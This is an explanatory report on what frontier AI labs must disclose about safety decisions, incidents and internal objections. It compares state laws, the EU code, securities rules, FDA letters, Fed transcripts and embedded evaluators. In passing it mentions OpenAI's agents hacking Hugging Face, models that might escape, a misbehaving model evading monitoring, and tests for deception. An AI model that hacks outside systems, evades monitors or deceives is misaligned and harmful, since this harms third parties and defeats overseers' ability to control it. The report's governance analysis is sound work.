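New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its core transparency duties resemble California's, and it now also defines large developers by revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Labs will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports and labs' quarterly summaries on internal use will be confidential and exempt from public records requests (PolicyRisk).

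The final version of New York's RAISE Act drops a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so the office may be able to demand more detail without new legislation. Davis Polk notes that both the office and the state's attorney general can enforce parts of the law.

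The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice, completed in July 2025, which they can use to show they comply. Meta refused to sign. Under the code's safety chapter, labs give the EU's AI Office their full safety frameworks and a risk report for each of their most advanced models. They publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

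The code comes closest to requiring the reasons for a decision. In its report on a model, a lab must justify accepting the model's risks, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. The lab gives this report to officials in confidence, and the requirement covers only decisions to proceed. Officials also can't be sure that the stated justification is the one that persuaded the lab's leaders.

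The AI Office's enforcement powers are new, but it can impose much larger fines than California can, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million.

### What Anthropic must tell investors

Anthropic's registration statement explains who elects its directors, while SB 53 doesn't require labs to disclose this much detail about who controls them. The filing also describes the directors' balancing duty, which legally allows them to put safety first, for instance by delaying a profitable model. But the duty doesn't require them to choose safety in any particular case, or to announce when they do.

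As a listed company, Anthropic must now file regular reports on its finances, the main risks to its business, important trends and major lawsuits. Its yearly proxy statement must describe the board's role in overseeing risk. Because these rules exist to inform investors, what a company must disclose depends largely on what would matter to them. Anthropic could easily have to disclose that it shelved a model if doing so lost it billions in sales, but it might not have to disclose a dangerous experiment that had no effect on its finances.

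Investors have some protection against vague warnings. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for reporting that its risks had not materially changed when it had already found a privacy flaw in its social network Google+. A lab that warns investors that a model might escape could face a similar suit if one of its models already has.

Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to give their stockholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts based on those standards. Anthropic's statement could be informative, but the board chooses the standards and does not have to explain individual decisions.

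### Objections and reasons

The table sorts these duties by what they reveal. New York's law will broadly match California's.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | Anthropic's securities filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Public | Officials; sometimes a public summary | Only as they bear on investors |
| Test results | Public summary for released models | Officials; sometimes a public summary | Only if important to investors |
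| Incidents | Officials; yearly public totals | Officials | Only if important to investors |
| Who decides | Public outline of governance practices | Officials, as part of the framework | Public, for the board and voting control |
| Objections raised | None | None required in the model report | A director's, on resigning over a disagreement |
| Reasons for the decision | Public, for changes to the framework | Officials, for going ahead with a model | No general duty |

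The last two rows are nearly empty. California requires a lab to give a public reason when it changes its framework, and the state's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives labs some incentive to be honest. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and labs do not have to disclose internal disagreement.

None of the AI laws requires a lab to explain why it removed an executive. Even if they had all been in force in November 2023, OpenAI's board could have issued the same statement when it dismissed Sam Altman.

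### What the scorecards measure

Several groups grade labs on their openness and safety practices. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve labs' safety frameworks in December 2025. The Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A lab that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, well above Anthropic, the highest scorer. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven labs scored zero on internal audit. However, the study measured labs' written promises, so a lab could score well and then ignore its own rules.

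The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is broader. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or lower. The governance grade is based partly on a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy. In 2026 the institute warned that many of the nine companies it was then assessing were quietly walking back their safety commitments, KQED reported.

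The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, checks whether companies disclose 100 kinds of information, mostly about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, though the researchers had also revised the criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. A company with a high score is open about its products but may still disclose little about how its board makes decisions.

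These scorecards are useful for comparing labs' written policies and spotting when one weakens, but much less useful for judging a particular decision, because the graders rely mainly on public documents and what companies choose to tell them.

### Models used only inside a lab

The public knows least about the models that labs use for their own research. SB 53 requires confidential summaries of any risk assessments, but it does not specify what labs must say about how they use these models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes fifteen questions for labs to answer about that use.

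| Subject | Examples of what a lab would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How its internal models differ from its public ones; how much of its internal computing they use |
| Use | Which tasks they do; how long they work without human direction |
| Safeguards | How the lab monitors them; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring |
| Governance | Which uses it prohibits; who has access; how it will respond to worrying behaviour |

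Charnock and colleagues argue that labs can share most governance information without much commercial harm. The public could get a general account, while regulators and trusted outside experts could get the sensitive details. Labs already publish some of this information. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic disclosed that it tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely.

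The argument is convincing for general procedures, since a rival would gain little from learning who receives an internal complaint. Charnock and colleagues did not study how much staff time or money reporting would take, though they expect most of it to be spent at the start. They also concede that a lab might avoid examining its own practices too closely if it had to publish what it found.

But even this detailed proposal includes no question about who approved a particular internal use, who objected, or why the objection failed. A lab could answer all five governance questions without giving outsiders enough information to follow a dispute.

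### Burden, security and liability

Critics of disclosure rules object to the burden of complying. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's quarterly summaries, due even when nothing has changed, could make useful information harder to find among routine paperwork. Charnock and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to let a lab reaffirm its last report unless its models or their uses have changed significantly.

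The labs do not seem to find the present burden intolerable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The request may have been partly an attempt to repair its reputation, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the existing law is too burdensome.

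Security is a better reason for secrecy, especially about safeguards. A precise description of a monitoring system could help a thief or a misbehaving model evade it. Information about how much computing power a lab gives its internal models could also prompt competitors to speed up. Labs can avoid much of this risk by publishing a summary and giving officials the details. Security is a weaker reason to conceal who approved a release.

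Officials then have to act on the reports they receive. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict the sharing of reports on internal use, so a warning that matters to national security could stay with a state agency that has little power to respond. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

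Companies also worry about liability. A frank risk assessment can become evidence against the lab that wrote it, and SB 53 does not promise immunity to labs that are candid. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the tech industry successfully lobbied to weaken the bill and that legislators dropped provisions on safety and liability. Fear of lawsuits can also make a disclosure law backfire. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a lab must report only the assessments it chooses to make, it has a reason to make fewer or less thorough ones. They recommend minimum standards for assessments and letting companies anonymise and combine some reports.

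Current laws don't require labs to disclose internal objections, which liability gives labs the strongest reason to hide. A written objection from a senior employee exposes a lab to more liability than a bad test result does, because it shows that the lab's leaders knew a model was risky and went ahead anyway.

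## Would publishing minutes, dissents or investigation reports help?

AI labs can mostly keep internal objections and the reasons for their decisions private, but some other institutions cannot. Listed American companies must explain certain resignations, the Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, and federal agencies must defend their reasons in court. The usual objection to such rules is that people speak less frankly when they expect an audience, or hold the real discussion elsewhere. Researchers have tested parts of that objection and found it partly right.

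### When a director resigns in protest

Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a listed company to describe a departing director's disagreement. As Eckstein and Granov (2024) explain in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, the company must file a "brief description of the circumstances" that it believes led to the resignation within four business days. It must also give the director a copy. If the director replies with a letter saying what the description got wrong, the company has two business days to publish the letter.

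The SEC interprets "disagreement" broadly. In 2007 it found that Hewlett-Packard had broken the rule by not disclosing that a director had quit over how the board handled a colleague accused of leaking. According to SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC, a dispute over that kind of process counts as a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. So a listed AI lab would have to disclose that a director had left because of how the board treated a dissenting colleague.

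In practice, companies hardly ever report a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings made by S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. In these filings, the companies disclosed 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives and attributed four of them to a disagreement. Even in those cases, the conflict had often become public before the filing.

Most people who leave a board have not quarrelled with anyone, so the low figure does not prove that companies hide disagreements. The total also includes executives, whom the disagreement rule does not cover. The sample leaves out companies that had dropped out of the index, and quarrels may be more common at those companies. But companies evidently do keep some disagreements quiet. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company's filing mentioned no disagreement. Journalists later reported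 that he had criticised its metaverse strategy at a board meeting.

Suppose that 5% of the 3,825 people, about 191, left over a disagreement, including the four whose disagreements were disclosed. Someone who reads a filing that mentions no disagreement should then lower their estimate of the chance that there was one from 5% to 4.9%, so the filing provides almost no reassurance.

Directors have personal reasons to keep quiet. In *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that independent directors were more likely to resign when the company was about to perform badly and when they had more of a reputation to protect. The evidence was consistent with directors obscuring why they left. In an earlier version of the paper, Bar-Hava and colleagues argued that candour could endanger a director's shares, business relationships and future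 board seats. An unexpected departure can still be informative. A CFA Institute (2017) digest of another study notes that bad events tend to follow surprise departures, though only on average, and that other explanations are possible.

Resigning can also be legally risky. In 2013 a Delaware judge let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against three independent directors of Puda Coal. The directors had learned that the chairman had transferred most of the company's assets to an affiliate, and they resigned, leaving him as the only director. A director who distrusts the head of an AI lab faces a similar problem, because resigning in protest would end her power to restrain him.

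Item 5.02 applies to Anthropic and Alphabet, but not to OpenAI, whose shares are not publicly traded. It also does not cover the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors, or the head of a safety team, such as Jan Leike when he left OpenAI. A law could extend it to all of them with little added burden. The rule would probably work better if it also required the person leaving, rather than the company, to give the reason. It does little harm to frank discussion because a director can say anything in the boardroom and then leave without writing a letter, which is also why the public learns so little from it.

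### The regulator's letter beside the press release

Another approach is to publish an account that the company did not write. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the manufacturer a "complete response letter" listing its reasons. For many years the FDA kept these letters secret, so the public usually had only the manufacturer's press release.

Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, had access to both the letters and the press releases. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), he and his colleagues examined all 61 applications that first received a letter declining approval from the agency's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. They split both kinds of document into separate statements and checked which ones matched.

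| | In the FDA's letters | Matched in press releases |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The manufacturers issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and 13 of the press releases they did issue matched nothing in the corresponding letter. Lurie said in comments published by Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the companies' disclosures were usually accurate. They misled people mainly by leaving information out, which is also the easiest way for an AI lab to mislead without lying.

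The 14% figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were, because the average letter contained about 11 statements and nobody expects a press release to repeat them all. FDA Law Blog's *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015) also pointed out that the study did not show how many of the companies had to report to the SEC. But lack of space does not explain why six of seven companies left out the higher death rate. The pattern also held for letters in which the FDA refused even to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

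The FDA published more than 200 old rejection letters in July 2025 and 89 more that September (Klock, Brossi and colleagues, 2025, *FDA Announces Prompt Disclosure of Complete Response Letters, Release of Additional Letters*). It promised to release new ones promptly. The FDA leaves the company's name in each letter but removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal details.

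The FDA has struggled to keep that promise. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that the agency paused the releases in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer. The FDA confirmed the pause in July and resumed publishing days later. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause, but by 2 December the agency had posted two letters from that same month. *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* (Jungman, 2025) points to an FDA regulation that forbids the agency to disclose that an application exists before approving it. This conflict makes the publication policy easy to challenge and easy for the next commissioner to drop.

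Publication may already be changing what companies write. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, advises them to draft press releases assuming that investors will soon see the letter itself. Nobody has yet repeated Lurie's comparison to find out whether companies are doing this.

Critics raise the same objection about frankness to publishing the FDA's rejection letters. RAPS's *Expert* reports a lawyer's argument that publication could hinder discussions between the agency and manufacturers. That is possible, but a rejection letter formally states a settled position, so publishing it threatens frankness less than publishing the minutes of a meeting does. The staff time needed for redaction may be the bigger obstacle. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, said that the agency had held back because of this work, not because companies objected. There would be less to redact for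 AI, since only a few labs release frontier models.

No American agency approves AI models, so nobody writes a letter like the FDA's. The nearest equivalent inside a lab is advice from a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which formally requested a delay twice. OpenAI could agree in advance to let the committee publish its own conclusions whenever the company announced a release. The company could propose redactions but not rewrite the text. The public would then know whether OpenAI had followed the committee's advice, though not necessarily why.

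### Transcripts after five years

The best evidence on how publication affects frankness comes from an accident at the Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, used to tape its meetings so that staff could write the minutes. The staff also kept typed transcripts going back to 1976, though most members thought that only the minutes survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the transcripts existed. He had warned that publicity could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later settled on a delay of about five years for new ones.

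Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody would read their words with what they said once they knew people would. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat did so in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to sort the words spoken at meetings under Greenspan's chairmanship (1987 to 2006) into topics.

A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 would be misleading, because the economy changed too. Hansen and his colleagues therefore looked at whether new members changed more than veterans. Newcomers have more to gain by impressing people outside the room, so publication should affect them more, while a recession affects everyone's conversation. Suppose that after 1993 newcomers cited 10 more figures per meeting and veterans cited 4 more. The method would attribute the difference of 6 to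 publication. (These numbers are invented.)

Hansen and his colleagues found evidence that publication both helped and harmed the discussion. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and used more numbers, which suggests they had prepared better. When it debated interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to Greenspan's themes. To compare the two effects, the economists measured how far each member's topics spread into colleagues' later remarks. The newer members became more influential after 1993, so the economists concluded that the gain from better preparation outweighed the harm.

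This result is encouraging, but influence over a conversation doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals after the same change. This finding matters more for an AI lab than the first, because good preparation is of little use if a safety committee's members won't tell a powerful chief executive that a model is not ready.

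People can also move their discussion to an unrecorded meeting, and the Bank of England's rules allow for this. After a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, the Bank decided not to record the early discussions of its interest-rate committee. It also decided to publish transcripts of the later meeting, where members explain their votes, after a delay of eight years. This lets members discuss half-formed ideas in private, but outsiders never see the stage at which members are most likely to change their minds.

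Votes are easier to publish than conversations. Since 2002, the Federal Reserve's committee has listed each member's vote in the statement it issues after a meeting, along with what any dissenters would have preferred. A lab's board could do the same for votes on releases and on changes to its safety framework, perhaps with a sentence or two from each dissenter. Directors could then object publicly without resigning. The lab would need to authorise this in advance, because directors have a duty of confidentiality.

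A lab that also wanted to publish transcripts would have to choose a delay. Under a five-year rule, the public couldn't read the discussions that led to Altman's removal in November 2023 until late 2028, long after the trial in *Musk v. Altman* revealed much of what happened. Technical secrets in AI lose their value in much less than five years. But directors also worry about lawsuits, and Delaware generally gives shareholders three years to sue over a breach of fiduciary duty, so many directors would resist a delay shorter than three years. The Federal Reserve's experience doesn't show how long the delay should be, because it only allows a comparison between a five-year delay and no publication.

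### Reasons that a court can test

A transcript shows what people said, but nobody has to decide whether they meant it. Courts sometimes do decide that about federal agencies. An agency must give reasons for its decisions, and a court judges each decision on the reasons given at the time, not on better ones the agency's lawyers think of later. The court normally looks only at the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided.

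*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how far such a test can go. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question because it needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

New York and other challengers sued. Ross then added a memo to the record acknowledging that he had been considering the question since soon after he took office, and that his department had asked the Justice Department whether it would request it. The government later added more than 12,000 pages of documents, and the trial judge allowed the challengers to question officials. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start. His staff had looked for another department to request it, and had tried the Department of Homeland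 Security before the Justice Department's civil rights officials agreed.

The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to the department. The court also held that Ross had the authority to add the question and that the evidence before him could reasonably have supported doing so. He lost because he had not given an honest reason for adding it. The administration dropped the question the following month.

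Chief Justice John Roberts set a sensible limit on the court's approach when he wrote that a court may not reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency also had unstated ones. If the same approach were applied to AI labs, a court would accept a safety explanation from a lab that delayed a model both because it was dangerous and because chips were scarce, but not from a lab that decided to delay for lack of chips and then looked for a danger to cite.

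The justices never established why Ross wanted the question, but they could reject his stated reason because it did not fit the emails and the sequence of events. Showing that a reason is false can therefore be much easier than finding the true one.

The case is also unusual. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that the ruling would invite challengers to search officials' files in many other cases. Courts ordinarily require strong evidence of bad faith before they look beyond the agency's record, which usually omits internal deliberations.

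The main evidence against Ross came from messages that officials had written without expecting a judge to read them. In one, from May 2017, he complained that nobody had acted on his months-old request for the question. Officials who learn from this case may put less in writing and telephone each other instead. The Federal Reserve's experience supports only a weaker version of this objection about frankness, because members of its committee could not easily avoid speaking at a recorded meeting.

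A lab would face a similar test only if three conditions were met. A law would have to require it to give reasons for certain decisions, which California now does only for changes to a safety framework. The lab would have to keep a decision record, written before the decision takes effect, that states the evidence, the objections, the reasons and the person responsible. And somebody, probably a state attorney general, would need the power to compare that record with the public explanation. Courts defer so heavily to corporate directors that they would not do this on their own initiative.

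Such a law would probably face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A lab could argue that a duty to explain its view of a model's dangers also forces it to speak on a disputed subject. A duty to keep the decision record and show it to investigators on request would be easier to defend.

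### Written reports on a lab's leaders

When a dispute is about a lab's leaders, the board often hires a law firm to investigate. The public then learns what the board chooses to release. After WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal, that was a short summary. OpenAI said the lawyers had evaluated management and governance issues raised with the old board, and others the lawyers had identified themselves, but it did not name any of them.

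WilmerHale can write a report that outsiders can use. In September 2021 the World Bank published the firm's written findings on *Doing Business*, the Bank's ranking of countries by how easy it was to run a company there. The lawyers described how staff, after pressure from senior officials, had changed China's data and raised the country from 85th place in a draft to 78th in the published ranking. They named Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive and by then headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF). She rejected their conclusions about her role. The IMF's board kept her after a review, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

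The report did not end that argument, but it let people outside the Bank compare the accusations against Georgieva with her reply. Altman's critics and defenders had no similar report to argue about in March 2024. They could have learned from a written report what Mira Murati said about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, instead of waiting two years to hear it.

The World Bank has legal immunities that companies lack, but companies have published such reports too. In April 2017 the independent directors of Wells Fargo released more than 100 pages on how the bank's employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. The report criticised John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division responsible, and the board took back a further $75 million of their pay. The report blamed managers more than the directors who had commissioned it. A published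 report can still be biased towards whoever commissioned it, but publication gives readers a better chance of noticing the bias.

Witnesses might be less frank if they expected publication, but nobody seems to have compared what witnesses say in investigations with and without a public report. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice, but this is weak evidence that publication deters witnesses, because she was already facing investigations that would have made silence prudent. The worry is reasonable for junior employees, who may fear retaliation, and leaving their names out of the report can protect them. It is a poor reason to conceal what a chief executive or director said, since those are the people the investigation is about.

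A lab could adopt a rule that any independent investigation of its chief executive or directors must produce a written report, and that the lab must publish the report within a fixed time. The rule could allow redactions only for junior employees' identities, trade secrets and details that would help someone attack a computer system, and require the lab to label each redaction with its reason. The person under investigation should be able to publish a reply alongside the report. The lab would risk losing legal privilege over related material, as Baylor University did. It could reduce that risk by hiring one person, such as a retired judge, to establish the facts, and a separate law firm to give legal advice.

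The lab should adopt the publication rule before it has a dispute. After a dispute, the winners control the board and have an interest in how much becomes public. Beforehand, the board does not know whom the next investigation will embarrass, so it has less reason to write the rule in anyone's favour.

### Sealing the minutes

Publishing minutes late creates a further problem, because a lab could rewrite them in the meantime. Cryptography can prevent this. A lab could seal its board's minutes with a hash, the kind of short code that Anthropic published for software flaws it could not yet describe safely. The smallest change to a text produces a completely different hash. As an illustration, the process might work like this:

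1. The board approves the minutes, and the company secretary adds a long string of random characters to the end.
2. The secretary computes the hash of the whole text, using a standard function such as SHA-256, which produces a code of 64 characters.
3. The lab publishes the hash that day in a place where it cannot change it later, such as a newspaper or a regulator's public register.
4. The lab stores the minutes and the random string, and shows them to nobody outside.
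5. Two years later it publishes both. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one in the newspaper.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. The random string matters because outsiders could otherwise guess a short or predictable text. Seven directors voting for or against a release can produce only 128 different voting records, so if the lab hashed the record alone, a rival could hash all 128 and see which one matched. If the lab added a random string of 128 binary digits, the rival would also have to guess the string, which has about 3 × 10^38 possible values.

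To cheat, the lab would need two different sets of minutes with the same hash, so that it could later publish whichever suited it. With a sound hash function of this length, finding such a pair takes about as many attempts as guessing the string, or roughly ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second.

The lab could still redact sensitive passages. It would hash each paragraph separately, with its own random string, then publish one hash of the full list of those hashes. If it later withheld paragraph 7, it would publish that paragraph's hash in place of the text. Readers could confirm that every other paragraph was original and that exactly one was missing.

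The method guards against only one kind of dishonesty, as the table shows.

| What the lab might do | Would the hash expose it? |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the minutes after a scandal | Yes |
| Refuse to publish the minutes, or claim to have lost them | Yes, but not what they contained |
| Seal several versions and publish the most flattering | Only if the lab must publish exactly one hash for each meeting |
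| Write false minutes in the first place | No |
| Leave out an objection | No |
| Settle the matter in a private call before the meeting | No |

A hash can prove that the minutes existed when it was published, but not that they are honest or complete. If OpenAI's board had published a hash in November 2023 of minutes stating only that it had lost confidence in Altman, releasing those minutes later would have added nothing to the press release.

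Directors could make falsifying the minutes riskier by checking the text before the secretary sealed it. Each director who accepted the minutes as a fair account would digitally sign the hash, and the lab would publish the signatures with it. If only six of seven directors signed, the public would know the same day that somebody disputed the record, but would not learn what the dispute was about until later.

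## Can an outsider check the reasons and keep the secrets?

Sealed minutes may not be opened until years after a dispute has ended, but an independent examiner could read them straight away. She would see the whole record, including test results and board papers, and publish only a conclusion of little use to hackers or competitors. Shareholders already rely on a similar arrangement when they read an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts without seeing its invoices. The public would have to trust that the examiner understood what she read and would also have published an unwelcome conclusion.

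### A secret that outsiders could check

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that now protect internet traffic. The companies would not name the methods or explain the attacks, though they had told the US government before going public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which got its information from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was valid, new and relevant to algorithms in current use.

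Few people can check the mathematics, but the public has good reason to believe the two labs. The British agency employs people who can follow such an argument, and it would look foolish if it vouched for a mistake. But it may have relied on American work instead of repeating it, which would make its confirmation less independent.

A claim like this is also unusually easy to test without learning the secret. An official who knew which method was affected could encrypt a message with that method and challenge the lab to read it. A correct answer would prove the weakness without revealing how the lab exploited it. A motive can't be tested this way, so an examiner who wants to know why a board voted as it did has to read documents, question people and use her judgement.

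Even a conclusion published without its details reveals some information. Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news. The Financial Times then reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance. That reassured banks, but attackers also learned not to look for a weakness there.

### Desks inside the lab

An embedded evaluator is an independent examiner who works inside a lab with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to admitting a team of them permanently. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. His precedent was the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picks out Amodei's most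 candid reason, which is that Anthropic's own reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

This job is mostly about risks and promises, including promises that outsiders can't check, but evaluators might also learn about motives. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how the company builds and deploys models, and can speak directly to employees. Anthropic has not announced any requirement that they report what they learn about the company's reasons.

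Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, the company can require them to remove some of the evidence.

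Money could compromise some of these evaluators more than others. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and has long declined payment from labs for its evaluations. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, earns part of its revenue by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. On the day they announced this, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Accenture does not meet the letter's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab it examines.

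### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors for a pilot: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot is much more restrictive than promised. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

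Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks of access to a handful of models and to some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

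Two of the pilot's terms would badly hamper an inquiry into motives. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model that a lab has decided to withhold is often used only internally, so the public could not read the findings it most needs. Apollo Research, under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a sensible precaution against gossip when Apollo is studying a model's behavior, because it can run its own tests. But the best evidence about a motive is often an employee's memory of a discussion, which Apollo cannot test in the same way, so it would need OpenAI's attestation to publish it.

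Transluce's complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee could therefore act on a finding even if redactions keep it from the public. The public would then depend on a committee whose proceedings have so far been confidential.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's own risk assessments since October 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions for the earliest of these reviews.

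The reviews have been critical. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the survey was poor evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

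METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but disagreed about its early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Holden Karnofsky had described enormous pressure inside Anthropic, under its older policy, to find that models had not crossed such thresholds. An outsider's opinion is especially valuable on a judgement open to such pressure. But METR assessed only whether Anthropic's judgement was sound, not whether the company had reached it through optimism, commercial pressure or an honest reading of unclear evidence.

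Readers also have to take a lot on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is both a safety reason and a commercial one. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different examiner might have reached a different view from the same files.

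### A supervisor who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that someone with a desk at the lab and the right to publish is only an auditor. They propose that labs write decision records and that a supervisor with the power to stop certain actions read them.

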